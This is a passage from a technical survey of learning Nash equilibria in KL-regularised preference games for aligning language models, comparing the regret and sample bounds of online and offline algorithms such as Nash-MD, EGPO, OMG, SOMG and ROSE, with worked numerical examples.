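In the cyclic example with a uniform reference, suppose the opponent gives each answer a third of the time. A brief answer then wins with probability 0.5 against another brief one, 0.8 against a detailed one and 0.2 against a friendly one, which averages 0.5. The other two answers also average 0.5 by symmetry. Because the win rates are equal, the regularised best response is the uniform reference itself, so the uniform policy is the equilibrium at every β.

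Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium also represents a divided population better. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size create a cycle with probabilities close to 2/3. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in group sizes switches it to another. The equilibrium changes smoothly. If one group is 30.3% of people and the other two are 34.8% each, it gives the three answers in those proportions. But the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF already makes the reward-maximising policy's switch more gradual. With these groups and a uniform reference, the Gibbs policy of the fitted reward gives the highest-reward answer only 44% of the time at β = 0.1, but 95% at β = 0.01.

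If preferences do follow the Bradley–Terry model, the game is unnecessary. Ye and colleagues point out that the game then splits into two separate reward problems if the payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the probability. Each player's best policy is the RLHF policy, whatever the opponent does.

### Quantal response and the duality gap

Economists knew this equilibrium before machine learning researchers adopted it. In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium to describe players who perceive their payoffs with random errors. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by β. This is the regularised Nash equilibrium for a uniform reference. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also uses the name "quantal response equilibrium" when the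 reference is a language model.

Without a penalty, a Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. With the penalty, the guarantee is

P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ ½ + β·KL(π*‖π_ref) − β·KL(π′‖π_ref),

so an opponent can beat the equilibrium policy only by moving further from the reference than that policy does.

The duality gap measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. It adds up what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses:

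gap(π, π′) = max_μ J(μ, π′) − min_ν J(π, ν).

Suppose both players always give the brief answer, with a uniform reference and β = 0.1. Each has a payoff of 0.5. Either could raise its payoff to 0.805 by switching mostly to friendly answers, a gain of 0.305, so the duality gap, which adds the two players' gains, is 0.61. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead measures how far a policy's worst penalised win rate falls below ½. When both players use the same policy, this is half the duality gap, or 0.305 here.

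### Self-play methods

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is to repeatedly replace the policy with the best response to itself. In the cyclic example, this works at β = 0.5, where each round removes about two-thirds of the remaining distance to the uniform policy. It fails when β is below about 0.17. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts with 40% brief answers and 30% of each of the other two kinds gives friendly answers 86% of the time after five rounds, and keeps cycling.

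Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which takes smaller steps and plays against a mixture of the current policy and the reference. After T updates, the final policy π_T satisfies KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)). Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing and running every past model.

Munos and colleagues tested a gradient-based version on summarisation, with PaLM 2 as the judge. With a weight of 0.125 on the reference in the mixture, it won 59% of comparisons against plain self-play and 84% against a policy trained only against the reference. It also won 60% against an RLHF baseline, but they caution that this comparison may not be fair because the two methods relied on different learned models.

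Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, add a look-ahead to each update. The method first predicts the next policy, then updates the current policy using win rates against the prediction. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on safety prompts. The EGPO model beat the reference in 77% of comparisons, against 73% for Nash-MD and 72% for MPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO won 53–56% of the time against Nash-MD and 51–53% against MPO. The judge was the same preference model used for training, so these figures measure how well each method optimised that model, not how much people would like the answers.

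Zhou and colleagues also see non-transitive preferences in their results, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference. No single score per model can explain both results. This pattern is weaker than a cycle, though, because both models beat the reference.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) re-implements Direct Nash Optimization, a self-play method from 2024, with other base models. Over three iterations, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. The original method had reached 33% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but against GPT-4 Turbo and with about ten times as many prompts. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites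 win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of 28.5% with Mistral 7B and 38.8% with Llama 3 8B for SPPO, another self-play method.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the idea from text to image generators, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) moves the search for the equilibrium from training to the time the model answers.

### Known payoffs

When the players know the payoffs, the penalty makes the equilibrium much faster to compute. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) studies two-player zero-sum games with a uniform reference. After every update, each player learns the exact average payoff of each of its actions against the opponent's current policy. An ideal update would respond to the opponent's next policy, which the player doesn't know yet, so the method predicts that policy with an extra step. EGPO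 is a version of this method.

The algorithm from Cen and colleagues converges linearly, with its distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinking by a factor of 1 − sβ per iteration, where s is the step size. With payoffs of at most 1 and the largest step size the theorem allows, reducing the KL divergence a thousandfold takes about 140 iterations at β = 0.1 and 1,400 at β = 0.01. The number of actions has almost no effect. Without the penalty, the usual guarantee is that the duality gap falls as 1/T after T iterations, so a thousandfold reduction takes a thousand times as many iterations. The algorithm can also approximate the unpenalised equilibrium if β is chosen in proportion to the target gap ε, but the number of iterations then grows as 1/ε.

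One player can provably achieve regret of order log T/β against any opponent. This doesn't show that the KL penalty saves data, because the result assumes the player sees exact payoffs for all its actions, including those it did not take.

Zhou and colleagues allow noisy estimates of the win rates. The expected duality gap then falls at the same linear rate until it reaches a floor proportional to the variance of the noise. Averaging n ratings per response divides that variance by n, so their theorem implies that the number of ratings needed to reach a duality gap of ε in the penalised game grows no faster than 1/ε. But the learner has to rate every possible response at every update, so it never has to choose which responses to try.

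### Unknown payoffs

Learners that had to make that decision did no better with the penalty than without it. Ye and colleagues gave the first guarantees for the penalised preference game when the learner must estimate the preferences from comparisons. Their online method plays the equilibrium of the estimated preferences and uses a second policy to find responses whose win rates are most uncertain. It needs about d²·log M/ε² comparisons, where d is an eluder-type dimension and M is the number of candidate preference functions. Their offline method's error falls as 1/√n. Both rates are slow, even though they are for the penalised objective.

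In experiments, a practical version of the online method won 78% of comparisons with an offline baseline. The baseline received no new data during training, so the advantage could come from the game formulation, the new data, or both.

In *Incentivize without Bonus*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose a method that explores by favouring payoff estimates under which the players would gain by changing their policies. For payoffs that are linear in d known features, the duality gaps add up to about d√T over T rounds, with or without the KL penalty. They describe their method as "agnostic to the power of KL regularization" and say that the penalty's main benefit is faster computation.

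In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023) use an entropy penalty only to stop the policies from cycling. The penalty fades over time, and they measure the duality gap in the game without the penalty. This gap falls as t^(−1/8) after t rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. Their players have less information, though, since neither observes the other's actions.

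### An equilibrium without a formula

Nayak and colleagues identify three technical obstacles to a fast rate in games. The most basic is that the equilibrium has no closed form. In the formulas given in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, a single agent's Gibbs policy depends only on the reference policy and the reward, but the equilibrium policy π* appears on both sides of its own equation.

This breaks the step that turns reward errors into a loss. For a single agent, the learned and best policies have logits that differ only by the reward error divided by β. In the game, let P̂ be the estimated preferences and π̂ their equilibrium. Up to a constant, the logits of π̂ and π* differ by 1/β times

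[ P̂(a ≻ π̂) − P(a ≻ π̂) ] + [ P(a ≻ π̂) − P(a ≻ π*) ].

The data control the estimation error in the first bracket. The second bracket is the change in an answer's win rate when the opponent plays π̂ instead of π*. It depends on the distance between the two policies, which is the quantity to be bounded, so the argument is circular.

Optimism fails for a related reason. The single-agent proof relies on the learner choosing an overrated action more often, which soon corrects the error. In the cyclic example with β = 0.05, suppose the learner overrates brief answers by believing that they beat detailed ones 90% of the time. At equilibrium, detailed answers become rarer, which helps friendly answers, and those beat brief ones. The share of friendly answers rises from 33.3% to 39.5%, while the share of brief answers falls to 31.6%, even though the learner overrates them.

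Against a fixed opponent, the best response is still a Gibbs policy, and Nayak and colleagues build their algorithms on that fact.

### Games with many steps

The other two obstacles arise only in games with several steps, so they do not affect the preference game for single responses. In a Markov game, which is like an MDP with two agents, both players' actions determine the rewards and the next state. The KL penalties apply at every step.

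A player's value now adds the opponent's KL penalties. This doesn't matter in a one-step game, where the player can't influence them. Over many steps, however, a player can steer towards states where the opponent moves far from its reference policy, and KL divergence has no upper limit. An opponent that always takes an action with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ adds log(10⁶)·β, or about 13.8β, to the player's value at each step. At β = 1 and a horizon of ten steps, the total is about 138, while the rewards add up to at most 10.

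In the single-agent proof, no true value exceeds H. The optimism bonus must cover the largest possible error of a least-squares fit, which grows with the range of the values being fitted. The learner limits that range by clipping its estimates at H after adding the bonus, and the clipped estimates are still optimistic. In a game, true values can exceed H, so clipping at H could push an estimate below the true value, and it would no longer be optimistic. Without clipping, neither the range nor the bonus has a limit. Nayak and colleagues recover an upper bound, of order H², by having the learner play only against equilibrium policies of its estimated game.

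The remaining obstacle concerns which functions the confidence bounds must cover. The learner fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Because that estimate comes from the same data, the bound must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce, and it widens with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different ones. Counting them is easy for a single agent because changing the Q-values by at most e changes the soft value by at most e.

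In the game, a player's optimistic value is what it can achieve under its raised Q-values when the opponent plays the equilibrium of the game defined by the unraised estimates. Without a penalty, a small change in those estimates could change the opponent's policy completely. Suppose the opponent has two actions whose estimated payoffs differ by 0.001. Reversing that difference makes the opponent switch from always taking one to always taking the other, and the player's value can jump by as much as the two actions differ under its raised Q-values. With the penalty, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the same reversal changes the probability of each action by only 0.5 percentage points. The penalty thus keeps the number of different value functions manageable, and when β is below 1, covering them adds only a factor of 1/β inside the logarithm of the regret bound.

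## Learning a game by playing it

Suppose a learner controls both players of a zero-sum game but does not know the payoffs. After each play, it sees a noisy payoff for the two actions chosen. The average payoff is A(i, j) when Player 1 takes action i and Player 2 takes action j. Player 1 wants this payoff to be high and Player 2 wants it to be low, and each has a KL penalty of strength β for leaving its own reference policy. At ICML 2026, Nayak and colleagues presented two algorithms with logarithmic regret for this setting. The equilibrium has no closed-form formula, but the best response to a fixed opponent does, so the algorithms hold one player's policy fixed while the other responds. Every bound below is for the penalised game.

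### OMG, one round at a time

The algorithm for one-step games is OMG, short for Optimistic Matrix Game. It assumes that A(i, j) is a linear function of d known features of the pair (i, j). If no pair of actions is informative about any other, each pair needs its own feature, so a game with three actions per player has d = 9. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit a payoff matrix Â to all past observations by least squares.
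2. Compute the regularised Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs Â. Call the two policies μ for Player 1 and ν for Player 2.
3. Compute a bonus b(i, j) for each pair, which is larger where past data reveal less about that pair. With a separate feature for each pair, it shrinks as 1/√N after N observations.
4. Compute Player 1's best response to ν when the payoffs are Â + b, and call it μ⁺. Compute Player 2's best response to μ when the payoffs are Â − b, and call it ν⁺.
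5. Play μ⁺ against ν once and μ against ν⁺ once, then add both observed payoffs to the data.

Many earlier optimistic algorithms for games gave each player its own optimistic payoffs and solved the two sets together. The resulting game was no longer zero-sum, so these algorithms computed only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions from which no player gains by switching to a fixed action. This equilibrium has no closed form. OMG computes an equilibrium only for the plain estimate Â, and adds the bonus after fixing the opponent's strategy.

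In the cyclic example with a uniform reference and β = 0.05, overrating brief answers made the equilibrium policy choose friendly answers more often. Now suppose OMG's estimates are correct but the one comparing brief and detailed answers is uncertain, so Player 1 gets a bonus of 0.1 for giving either one against the other. The equilibrium policy ν is uniform. Against it, the optimistic win rates of brief and detailed answers rise from 0.5 to 0.533, so μ⁺ chooses each of them 40% of the time and friendly answers only 20%. The learner therefore collects more data on the uncertain comparison.

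### One bandit for each player

Player 1's part of the duality gap is what Player 1 could gain by best-responding to ν instead of playing μ. With ν fixed, each action i has an ordinary reward, the average of A(i, j) over actions j drawn from ν. The true best response, μ⁺ and μ are then all Gibbs policies with the same reference and the same β. The best response uses the true payoffs, μ⁺ uses Â + b, and μ uses Â. The penalty on ν is the same in all three cases and cancels.

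Nayak and colleagues split Player 1's possible gain into two parts, using μ⁺ as the dividing point. One part is the amount by which the true best response beats μ⁺, which is at most 4/β times the average squared bonus when μ⁺ plays ν. This bound is the single-agent result for optimistic learners, which applies because Â + b is never below the true payoff.

The advantage of μ⁺ over μ needs a separate argument, because Â can err in either direction. The loss formula averages squared errors under some policy between μ and μ⁺. Moving from μ towards μ⁺ shifts probability to actions with large bonuses, so the average squared bonus is highest at μ⁺. This part of the gain is therefore at most 1/β times the average squared bonus under μ⁺, and the two parts together are at most 5/β times that average. The learner plays μ⁺ against ν in every round, so it keeps collecting data that shrink these bonuses.

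The same argument with the roles reversed covers Player 2. Squared bonuses add up only logarithmically, as they did for one agent, so the regret is at most of order

min{ d√T, d²·log²T/β },

leaving out logarithms in the first term. Both bounds hold for the same algorithm, so the learner does not need to know in advance which is smaller.

For a single agent whose reward is linear in d features, KL-UCB also has a bound of order d²·log²T/β. The game is harder only because its features describe pairs of actions, so with K unrelated actions per player, d is K² instead of K. With three actions per player, d is 9. Ignoring constants, the d²·log²T/β bound then falls below d√T after about 4.5 million rounds at β = 1 and 1.7 billion at β = 0.1.

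The regret bound implies that about d²/(βε) samples are enough to find policies with a duality gap of at most ε. This guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds, which is impractical to store when each policy is a language model. Using the policies from one randomly chosen round avoids this problem, and their expected duality gap has the same bound.

### SOMG and the enlarged bonus

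Nayak and colleagues extend the method to games with H steps in SOMG, short for Super-Optimistic Markov Game. Rewards and transition probabilities are now linear in d features of the state and the two actions. SOMG keeps three estimates of every value: a plain one, a raised one for Player 1 and a lowered one for Player 2. Before each round, it works backwards from the last step:

1. Fit three functions to past data, each predicting the reward at this step plus one of the three estimated values of the next state.
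2. Add a bonus to the raised prediction, subtract it from the lowered one, and clip all three to fixed ranges.
3. In each state, solve the regularised one-step game defined by the plain estimates. This gives μ and ν.
4. Compute Player 1's best response to ν under the raised estimates and Player 2's best response to μ under the lowered ones.
5. Use these policies to compute the three values of each state, then repeat for the step before.

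The learner then plays one episode with μ⁺ against ν and one with μ against ν⁺.

Ordinary optimism requires only that the raised estimate be at least as high as the true value. That is enough to compare μ⁺ with the true best response, but not with μ. Comparing μ⁺ with μ requires the raised estimate to exceed the plain estimate by at least as much as the plain estimate exceeds the true value of continuing with μ and ν. In a one-step game this always holds, because the raised estimate is b above the plain one, and the plain one is at most b too high. With several steps it is not guaranteed, because the raised and plain estimates come from separate fits with separate errors.

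Suppose the correct prediction at some step is 5.0 for both fits, and the raised fit can be wrong by up to 0.3 and the plain fit by up to 0.1. In the worst case, the raised fit gives 4.7 and the plain fit gives 5.1. An ordinary bonus of 0.3 lifts the raised estimate to the correct value of 5.0, but this is still below the plain estimate. The plain estimate is 0.1 too high, so the condition requires a raised estimate of at least 5.2. SOMG therefore adds twice the plain fit's margin of error to the bonus, which here is another 0.2 and brings the raised estimate to 5.2. Nayak and colleagues call this superoptimism and prove, by working backwards through the steps, that it makes the condition hold at every step.

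Superoptimism adds little to the regret. The ordinary bonus is of order d·H², while the plain fit's margin of error is only of order √d·H, so enlarging the bonus changes the constant in the regret but not its rate.

### Where the extra horizon factors come from

SOMG's regret is at most of order d³·H⁷·log²T/β, compared with d³·H⁵·log²T/β for a single agent in the same kind of model. The extra factor of H² comes from the opponent's KL penalties, which count towards a player's value and are limited only because the opponent plays an equilibrium policy of the estimated game.

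The plain estimates lie between 0 and H, so the opponent could avoid the penalty by switching to its reference policy, and its estimated value would fall by at most H. Its penalty at each step is therefore at most H, and its total penalty over H steps is at most H². A player's true value against this opponent can be of order H², so the raised estimates have to allow for values that large.

SOMG clips the raised estimates at 3H² at the first step, and the factor of 3 keeps them superoptimistic even when they are clipped. The plain estimate is at most H and the true value of continuing with μ and ν can be as low as −H², so the plain estimate can be too high by as much as H + H². A raised estimate of 3H² exceeds the plain one by at least 3H² − H, which is always at least H + H².

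The bonus grows with the range of values the learner has to fit, and the regret bound adds up squared bonuses:

| Source of the factor | One agent | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Squared range of the fitted values | H² | H⁴ |
| Squaring a sum of up to H errors | H | H |
| Adding up the losses at H steps | H | H |
| Adding up the uncertainty at H steps | H | H |
| Total | H⁵ | H⁷ |

If Player 2 has only one action, it always follows its reference policy, so the ceiling returns to H and the bound to H⁵. Nayak and colleagues suggest that bonuses based on the observed variance could remove a factor of H²·d from the bound for games.

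SOMG also has a slow bound of order d^(3/2)·H³·√T. The earlier method in *Incentivize without Bonus*, which makes no statistical use of the penalty, has a tighter bound of d·H^(3/2)·√T. For d = 10, H = 10 and β = 1, and ignoring constants, SOMG's fast bound falls below that earlier bound only after about 6 × 10²¹ episodes. SOMG therefore shows that logarithmic regret is possible in games with many steps, but its guarantee is no better than the earlier method's at any realistic scale.

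### Greedy sampling with general preferences

In the preference game for alignment, both players share one equilibrium policy, so learning a single policy is enough. Wu and colleagues showed that such a game can be learned without a bonus. Their learner works as it does under the Bradley–Terry model, except that it fits one of M candidate preference models instead of a reward function and plays that model's equilibrium policy π̂.

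The ratio bound that greedy sampling relies on for a single agent also holds in the game. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so under any preference model the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy. This holds even when the equilibrium has no closed form.

The opponent's policy depends on the estimated preferences, so the proof must also avoid a circular argument. Wu and colleagues do this by comparing π̂ with ρ, the opponent's true best response to π̂. Under the estimated preferences, the best response to π̂ is π̂ itself. The difference between π̂ and ρ therefore depends only on the error in the estimated preferences, which the data control.

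The resulting bound is logarithmic in T but has a very large constant. Wu and colleagues state it with a factor of exp(1/β), but their full derivation gives

(4/β) · e^(3/β) · (4e^(6/β)/β² + 1) · d · log(MT/p),

where d is the eluder dimension of the preference models and p is the failure probability. The factor in front of d is about 130,000 at β = 1 and 8 billion at β = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the corresponding factors are 80 and 1,200. Always playing the reference policy loses at most 0.125 per round at β = 1, so at that strength the bound is informative only when T is more than about a million times d·log(MT/p).

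In September 2026, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* removed the eluder dimension from the guarantee for general preferences, as it did for rewards. It also gives an optimistic algorithm for general preferences, which again has the better guarantee when the penalty is weak.

### A quadratic bound without the Gibbs formula

Wu and colleagues use the formula for a best response under a KL penalty, as do Nayak and colleagues. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves that this formula isn't necessary for a preference game. The argument requires only that the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

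A simplified version for the KL penalty shows why. Let X be the loss of π̂ (how far its worst penalised win rate falls below ½). Let ρ be the opponent's true best response to π̂, and let D be the sum of |ρ(a) − π̂(a)| over all responses a.

1. If the estimated preferences were correct, π̂ would be the equilibrium and no opponent could push its penalised win rate below ½. The loss X is therefore at most the error in the estimated win rate of π̂ against ρ.
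2. Every preference model gives π̂ a win rate of exactly ½ against itself, so this error disappears when ρ = π̂. Otherwise it is at most e·D, where e is the largest error in the estimated win rate of π̂ against any single response.
3. If the opponent played π̂ instead of ρ, it would lose exactly X. Because the penalty is strongly convex, this loss is at least βD²/2, so D is at most √(2X/β).
4. Together, these give X ≤ e·√(2X/β), and therefore X ≤ 2e²/β.

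The learner estimates that brief answers beat detailed ones 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. At β = 0.05, its equilibrium policy gives brief answers 31.6% of the time, so e is 0.0316 and the bound is 0.04. The actual loss is 0.005.

This bound has no factor exponential in 1/β. The exponential factors in the analysis of greedy sampling come from relating errors under one policy to data from another. Lee and colleagues avoid that step by making assumptions about the preferences and the data.

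They assume that each response a has a vector φ(a) of d features, and that a beats b with probability σ(φ(a)ᵀΘφ(b)). Here σ is the logistic function or something similar, and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed, so that the probabilities for a over b and b over a add up to 1. This bilinear model can represent cycles. If the feature vectors of the three answers in the cyclic example are unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, then a Θ with rows (0, 1.6) and (−1.6, 0) gives each of the three preferences a probability of 0.8. Two features are enough to represent this cycle. Like a language model's internal representations, the features describe single responses rather than pairs.

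The data assumption is that the available responses cover the feature space. A constant C_min measures how well they do so, and poor coverage makes it small. Greedy sampling then has regret of order

min{ d⁴·log²T/(β·C_min), d²·√(T/C_min) }.

The factor d⁴ is less of a disadvantage against OMG than it appears, because OMG's bound grows as the square of the number of features. Describing a pair of responses by the products of their features takes about d² features, so OMG's bound then grows as about d⁴ too.

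Lee and colleagues also analyse a method for large d that explores for n rounds and then keeps one policy, using the fact that Θ has low rank, at most 2r. Leaving out constants and C_min, exploration adds about n to the regret, and each later round adds about r/(βn), because the loss is quadratic in the error. The total, n + rT/(βn), is smallest when n is about √(rT/β), and the regret is then of the same order. If the loss were only linear in the error, the best n and the regret would be of order r^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With T = 1,000,000, r = 1 and β = 1, the penalty reduces exploration from about 10,000 rounds to 1,000. Regret of order √T grows faster than the regret of greedy sampling, but this bound has no separate factor of d, so it can be smaller in short runs with many features.

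The same proofs cover other strongly convex penalties, including the chi-squared divergence. The fast rates in preference games therefore come from the penalty's curvature and are not special to KL.

### Whose loss the bounds count

The five results use different assumptions and definitions of regret. In the table, d is the dimension of the features of pairs for OMG and SOMG, the eluder dimension for Wu and colleagues, and the dimension of the features of single responses for Lee and colleagues.

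| Result | Assumption | Growth with T | Growth as β shrinks | Players counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMG, Nayak and colleagues | Payoffs linear in features of pairs | d²·log²T | 1/β | Both |
| SOMG, Nayak and colleagues | Linear rewards and transitions | d³·H⁷·log²T | 1/β | Both |
| Greedy sampling, Wu and colleagues | M candidate preference models | d·log(MT) | e^(9/β)/β³ | One |
| Greedy sampling, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* | M candidate preference models | Power of log T, without d | Weaker than optimism at small β | One |
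| Greedy sampling, Lee and colleagues | Bilinear preferences and feature coverage | d⁴·log²T/C_min | 1/β | One |

Nayak and colleagues add up duality gaps, which measure how much both players could gain by changing their policies. The preference results measure only how far Player 1's policy falls short against its worst-case opponent. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that developers deploy only one policy. In a preference game where both players use the same policy, the duality gap is twice the one-player loss, so the choice of measure changes the bounds only by that factor. The choice matters more when the players have different actions or references, because a bound on Player 1's loss then does not limit Player 2's.

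Both definitions of regret also leave out some of what the learner plays. OMG's regret measures μ and ν, but the learner collects data with μ⁺ and ν⁺ instead. In the cyclic example, the round adds nothing to the regret because the estimated equilibrium was exactly right, even though Player 1 played the 40–40–20 policy. Wu and colleagues leave out the second response, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model.

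### Lower bounds

Single-agent lower bounds limit how much these results could improve. A game in which Player 2 has only one action is a bandit, so the lower bound of K·log T/β that Ji and colleagues proved for K actions also applies to zero-sum games. For such a game with unrelated actions, d = K and OMG's upper bound is about K·log T times this lower bound.

Preference games also contain bandits, though less obviously. Suppose each answer gets a random rating of 0 or 1, the higher rating wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Then a beats b with probability ½ + (r(a) − r(b))/2, where r is the average rating. Player 1's loss in this game equals its loss in a bandit with rewards r/2, and one comparison gives no more information than one rating of each answer. The hard bandit problem of Ji and colleagues therefore becomes a hard preference game, and regret of order K·log T/β is unavoidable there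 too. This bound has no exponential factor, so it leaves open whether greedy sampling's regret really grows with e^(9/β) or the factor only reflects a loose proof.

The gap is larger for games with many steps. Liu's lower bound for MDPs, converted from transitions to episodes, grows roughly as H²/(βε), while SOMG's sample complexity grows as H⁷/(βε). None of these lower bounds involves a second player with real choices, so they cannot show whether learning a game is inherently harder than learning a single-player problem.

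### Simulations

The work on OMG and SOMG is entirely theoretical. Wu and colleagues also ran their small simulation of greedy sampling with general preferences. The optimistic method with a proven guarantee was too hard to implement, so they compared greedy sampling with a substitute that draws candidates for the second response from the current policy and keeps the winner of a small tournament. Greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret, as it did under the Bradley–Terry model. The comparison is only a rough test of optimism, because the tournament favours responses that are likely to win, while the theoretical method selects responses whose win rates are uncertain.

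To find each equilibrium, they repeatedly replaced the policy with the best response to itself. This procedure converged in their experiments, which used β = 1, ½ and ⅓. In the cyclic example, it fails when β is below about 0.17. A simulation with a weaker penalty may therefore need a more stable solver, such as the extragradient method that Nayak and colleagues recommend.

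## Learning a game from a fixed dataset

A learner that plays a game can try a promising deviation and observe its reward, but one with a fixed dataset has to evaluate deviations using only the action pairs in the data. Every bound below is for the penalised game, and n is the size of the dataset.

### Why data on the equilibrium are not enough

Good data on the optimal policy are enough for a pessimistic learner when there is a single agent, but not in a game. Suppose half of a dataset compares brief answers with each other, and the other half compares detailed answers with each other. People prefer one of the two kinds 80% of the time, but the dataset never compares a brief answer with a detailed one. Without a KL penalty, both players always give the preferred kind at equilibrium, so half of the dataset consists of the comparisons that occur there. But the two answers in every comparison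 are equally likely to win, so the learner cannot tell which half that is. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the learner's safest choice is to give both kinds equally often. Either player could then gain 0.086 by deviating, however large the dataset.

To recognise an equilibrium, a learner needs to know what each player would get by deviating while the other keeps to its equilibrium policy. Unilateral coverage therefore requires data on every pair of policies in which at least one player follows its equilibrium policy, but not on pairs in which both deviate. Zhang and colleagues define the coefficient C_uni as the largest average of D² over the required pairs, where D² now measures how well the data determine the payoff of a pair of actions. They credit Cui and Du (2022) with proving that learning zero-sum games offline requires this kind of coverage in the worst case.

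The KL penalty helps a little because regularised policies give every action some probability, so data drawn from the equilibrium include some deviations. These are very rare when the penalty is weak. In the example, about one pair in 200 would compare a brief answer with a detailed one at β = 0.05, and about one in 1.6 million at β = 0.02.

### Least squares without pessimism

For one-step zero-sum games, Zhang and colleagues use a method with two steps:

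1. Fit a payoff function to the data by least squares, choosing from M candidates.
2. Compute the regularised Nash equilibrium of the game with the fitted payoffs, and return its two policies.

The earlier offline method of Ye and colleagues first subtracts a margin from Player 1's estimated payoffs, so that they are very likely too low. Player 1's policy then does at least as well against any real opponent as estimated. Its loss is at most the amount by which the equilibrium policy's payoff is underestimated. Because that amount is an average error, not a squared one, the bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√n.

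Unilateral coverage helps explain why the new method works without a margin. If Player 2 has only one action, the game is a bandit, and unilateral coverage becomes all-policy coverage, which requires data on everything Player 1 might do. A single agent with that coverage does not need pessimism either. Pessimism lets a single agent learn from data with weaker coverage, but in a general game the learner needs data on deviations even if it is pessimistic.

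### How the errors cancel

The proof has to deal with the circular argument described earlier, in which each player's policy depends on the other's. For a single prompt, let g be the true payoffs, ĝ the fitted payoffs and E = ĝ − g the error. Let d₁ = π̂₁ − π₁* and d₂ = π̂₂ − π₂* be the differences between the learned and equilibrium policies. Let g(p, q) be the sum of p(a)·q(b)·g(a, b) over all pairs of actions (a, b), and define ĝ(p, q) and E(p, q) in the same way.

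Each learned policy is a best response in the fitted game, and each equilibrium policy is a best response in the true one. Comparing the two conditions for Player 1 gives

β·S₁ = ĝ(d₁, π̂₂) − g(d₁, π₂*) = g(d₁, d₂) + E(d₁, π₂*) + E(d₁, d₂),

where S₁ is the sum of the KL divergences between π̂₁ and π₁* in both directions. Player 2 wants the payoff to be low, so the signs reverse:

β·S₂ = −g(d₁, d₂) − E(π₁*, d₂) − E(d₁, d₂).

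The term g(d₁, d₂) caused the circularity, because it depends on how far both policies have moved. The term E(d₁, d₂) involves errors on pairs where both players deviate, which the data may not cover. Both terms cancel when the equations are added, leaving

β·(S₁ + S₂) = E(d₁, π₂*) − E(π₁*, d₂).

The other errors cancel because the same payoffs enter the two players' conditions with opposite signs, a property called skew-symmetry. This leaves only errors against an equilibrium opponent, which unilateral coverage controls.

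Let e be the largest error in the average payoff of any single action against the equilibrium opponent. The equation implies that the total change in the two policies, adding up the absolute changes in all probabilities, is at most 2e/β. A change of that size in one player's policy shifts the other's payoffs by a similar amount, and the softmax inequality then turns the shift into a loss of order (e/β)²/β, or e²/β³. The payoff errors also cause a direct loss of order e²/β. With coverage, e² is of order C_uni·log M/n, so the duality gap is at most of order

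(1/β + 1/β³) · C_uni · log M / n.

### What the cubic factor costs

The bound falls as 1/n, but it grows quickly as the penalty weakens. Ignoring coverage, constants and logarithms, it drops below 1/√n only once n exceeds about 1/β⁶, which is 10⁶ at β = 0.1 and 10¹² at β = 0.01. For a single agent, this threshold is about 1/β².

The cyclic example shows how loose the bound can be. At β = 0.05, a learner that overrates brief answers against detailed ones by 0.1 has e = 0.033, because the equilibrium opponent gives detailed answers a third of the time. With the proof's constants, the bound on one player's loss is about 89, while the actual loss is 0.005. For the same mistake, the bound 2e²/β from online preference learning was 0.04. That bound uses errors measured against the learned policy, whereas a fixed dataset may only cover the equilibrium policy. The factor 1/β³ comes from converting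 between errors against these two policies. Nobody has proved a lower bound that shows whether this factor is necessary.

Solving the fitted game exactly may require a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play. Both players start at the reference policy. At each update, each player takes a weighted geometric average of its current policy and its best response to the opponent's current policy, with weight 2/(t + 2) on the best response at update t, counting from zero. These shrinking steps prevent the endless cycling that full best responses can cause when the penalty is weak. After T updates, the final pair of policies has an additional duality gap of order 1/(β√T).

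The updates use no new data, but T has to grow as n² for this extra term to shrink at the 1/n rate. The extragradient methods described earlier converge linearly when the payoffs are known. Fitted payoffs are known, so these methods should need far fewer updates.

### Games with many steps

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* extends the method to games with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Its algorithm, ROSE (Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium), works backwards from the last step, as the online algorithm SOMG does, but adds no bonuses to its estimates. In each state, it solves the regularised game that these estimates define. The coverage condition applies at every step, to the states and actions that arise when one player follows its equilibrium policy and the other deviates in any way.

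For n trajectories, the stated bound on the duality gap is of order (H⁵/β + H⁹/β³)·C_uni·log M/n. A variant, SOS-MD (Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent), replaces the exact solution at each step with T self-play updates, which adds an error of order H⁴/(β√T).

Both results depend on a condition that is much more restrictive than it looks. After rearranging, it is

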